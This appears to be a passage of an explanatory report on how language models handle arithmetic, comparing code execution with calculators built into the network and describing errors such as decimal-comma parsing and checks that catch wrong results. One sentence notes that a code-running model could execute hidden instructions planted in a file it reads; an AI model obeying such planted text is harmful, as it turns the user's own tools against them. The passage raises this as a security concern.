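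This version solved 49.1% of 1,069 school word problems that Mohsenvand had not used before, while the original model, without a sheet, solved 54.9%. The version with the sheet used it on 619 of the problems and got 292 of them wrong, although the sheet's arithmetic was exact. The original model, doing its own arithmetic, got 251 of the same problems wrong. The extra training evidently weakened the model's reasoning more than the sheet helped. Large models are much better at word problems, so these rates do not carry over to them.

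A model may also fail to call the tool when it needs it. The original model, prompted with four examples, called the sheet in only 81% of the cases that needed it. Larger models have the same problem to some degree, as Bie and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Herambourg and colleagues put everyday questions to five chatbots, and their results give another estimate. If code had removed all the calculation slips and rounding errors and nothing else had changed, the chatbots would still have missed about 15% of the questions, mostly because of wrong formulas and assumptions. The figure is rough, partly because an answer can contain more than one mistake.

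Data analysis offers many chances for such mistakes, and a script usually runs without complaint. Suppose the chemist's instrument exports decimal commas, and the model pastes the readings into the script unchanged:

```
readings = [20,9, 31,6, 45,8, 63,9, 85,5]
```

Python treats this as a list of ten whole numbers and returns a mean of 28.1 instead of 49.54. The output shows no sign of a problem, and 28.1 lies between the smallest and largest readings.

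The choice of formula can have a similar effect. The standard deviation of the five readings is 23.0 if the program divides by the number of readings and 25.8 if it divides by one fewer, which is the usual choice for a sample. Both results are exact, but only one can be what the chemist wants. In their benchmark, Kreitner and colleagues ask only for "the std" of a list, but their description of the task uses the first formula, so their scoring may have counted a model that used the second as wrong.

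Programs can also make numerical errors, although these are rare with ordinary data. Kreitner and colleagues give the example of averaging 10¹⁴, 10⁻⁵ and −10¹⁴ in Python. The true mean is about 0.0000033, but the usual calculation returns 0 because a 64-bit number near 10¹⁴ cannot store the fifth decimal place. Python has a more accurate summation function that avoids this, but the model has to choose it for such data.

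### The case for moving the calculator inside

Researchers who build a calculator into the network most often justify it by speed, since separate programs can already do exact arithmetic with little computation. Kreitner and colleagues object that a model which uses tools must recognise each calculation, write it out and wait for the answer. *IGC* adds that the data have to move between the graphics processor and the main processor. Reasoning in text is slower still. With its reasoning set to the maximum, GPT-5 used an average of 19,709 tokens to find the standard deviation of two to five numbers, and 34.4% of its answers were right to 15 digits.

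This is a good argument for a model that needs a small sum in the middle of a sentence, but a much weaker one for a dataset. Every method except the script needs the numbers to pass through the network, so a thousand readings take at least a thousand tokens even with BitTokens. Sketchpad takes about a tenth of a second per step, and adding 1,000 three-digit readings one after another takes at least 2,997 steps, or about five minutes. Percepta's system uses at most five tokens per instruction, so it executes at least 6,000 instructions a second, while the processor it runs on executes billions.

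*IGC* points out that a language model never learns the true result of a calculation during pretraining unless it can work it out, so it learns plausible guesses that developers later have to train away. If the calculator were part of the network from the start, the model could learn to build on exact results. One experiment gives this some support. Adding a trainable path around the calculator, so that the model could also use its own guesses, made the final accuracy lower than with the calculator alone. Kreitner and colleagues similarly note that a model that sends every calculation to a separate program cannot use the intermediate numbers within its layers.

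Ordinary training handles the exact methods badly. BitTokens trains like any other input but gets about 2% of answers wrong. The calculator in *IGC* is exact, but it blocks the training signal and needs labelled examples. Percepta's system consists of standard transformer parts, which suggests that the training signal could pass through it, but it always looks up the single best match. A small change in the query usually leaves that match unchanged, so training gets no indication of how to improve the lookup. Tzamos proposes mixing the few best matches, which would make training easier but give up some exactness. *IGC* presents pretraining with a calculator as future work, so its benefit is still a prediction.

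Another reason to put exact arithmetic inside the network is to avoid depending on outside programs. Tzamos compares tool use to flying: people built aeroplanes but still can't fly, and a model that calls a program still can't compute. This is a fair point about models, but a scientist analysing data mainly wants the correct result, whether the network or a separate program computes it. Tzamos also describes multiplication as nearly impossible for language models without tools. That is no longer true of the best models, which made no multiplication errors in Mohsenvand's test.

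A model that runs code can run harmful code, for example if a file it reads contains hidden instructions. OccamLLM avoids this security risk because its set of operations is fixed. This may matter to laboratories with confidential data, although they can also run scripts in an isolated environment with no network access.

For a scientist, an outside program is usually more transparent, since a two-line script is easier to check than millions of tokens of machine instructions. Tzamos argues the opposite, that a record of every step is more transparent than an outside program's answer.

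Code is therefore the better choice for data analysis at present. Calculators inside the network are more promising for incidental calculations, such as a unit conversion in the middle of an argument, where writing a script is cumbersome and the model may skip the calculation instead.

### Noticing a wrong result

When a program does the arithmetic, the model's own numerical ability still affects the steps before and after the calculation. The model has to read the data correctly before the program runs, and a script can't fix the kind of unit error that Atta-Duncan found.

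After the program runs, a sense of size could reveal an error, such as the mean of 28.1 caused by the decimal commas. Three of the chemist's five readings are above 45 and the other two are above 20, so the mean cannot be as low as 28.1. Noticing this takes no exact arithmetic, only an estimate accurate to within perhaps 20%.

Models seem able to produce such estimates. Kreitner and colleagues tested GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum, which makes its replies close to direct answers. Their scores combine exact answers with near misses, but it is possible to separate the two and work out how far off a typical wrong answer was:

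| Task | Exactly right (%) | Typical error of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Division | 6.6 | 0.04% |
| Powers and roots | 2.4 | 0.6% |
| Standard deviation of two to five numbers | 3.8 | 2% |

These are geometric averages, so many close answers could mask a few very large errors, and the company's system may have done processing that the researchers couldn't see. Even so, the model almost never got the standard deviation exactly right, though its answers were usually close enough to catch a result ten times too large.

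Kreitner and colleagues measured how accurate the estimates are, but not whether a model compares them with the output of its own script. A direct test would be to plant a fault in the script and count how often the model reports a problem. Mohsenvand ran a test of this kind, but on a conventional checking program. For algebra problems, the program substitutes each solution back into the equation, and it rejected all 200 wrong solutions that Mohsenvand planted. When Mohsenvand corrupted one number in the middle of a calculation, the program rejected 185 of 200 runs. In the other 15, the corruption had not changed the answer.

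Such checks also work for data analysis, without relying on the model's sense of number. A script can confirm that it has read five values and not ten, that no solubility is negative, and that the mean lies between the smallest and largest readings. The check on the mean would have accepted 28.1, but the count would have caught the mistake. Someone still has to choose the checks, and a model that can interpret the readings is well placed to suggest them. Mohsenvand's program is also limited by its choice of check, since substituting solutions into an equation shows that they are correct but not that there are no others.

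A chemist can use the model's estimate by asking for it before the script runs. The model can then compare the script's result of 28.1 with its earlier estimate of "about 50". If it sees 28.1 first, it may simply produce reasons to accept it.
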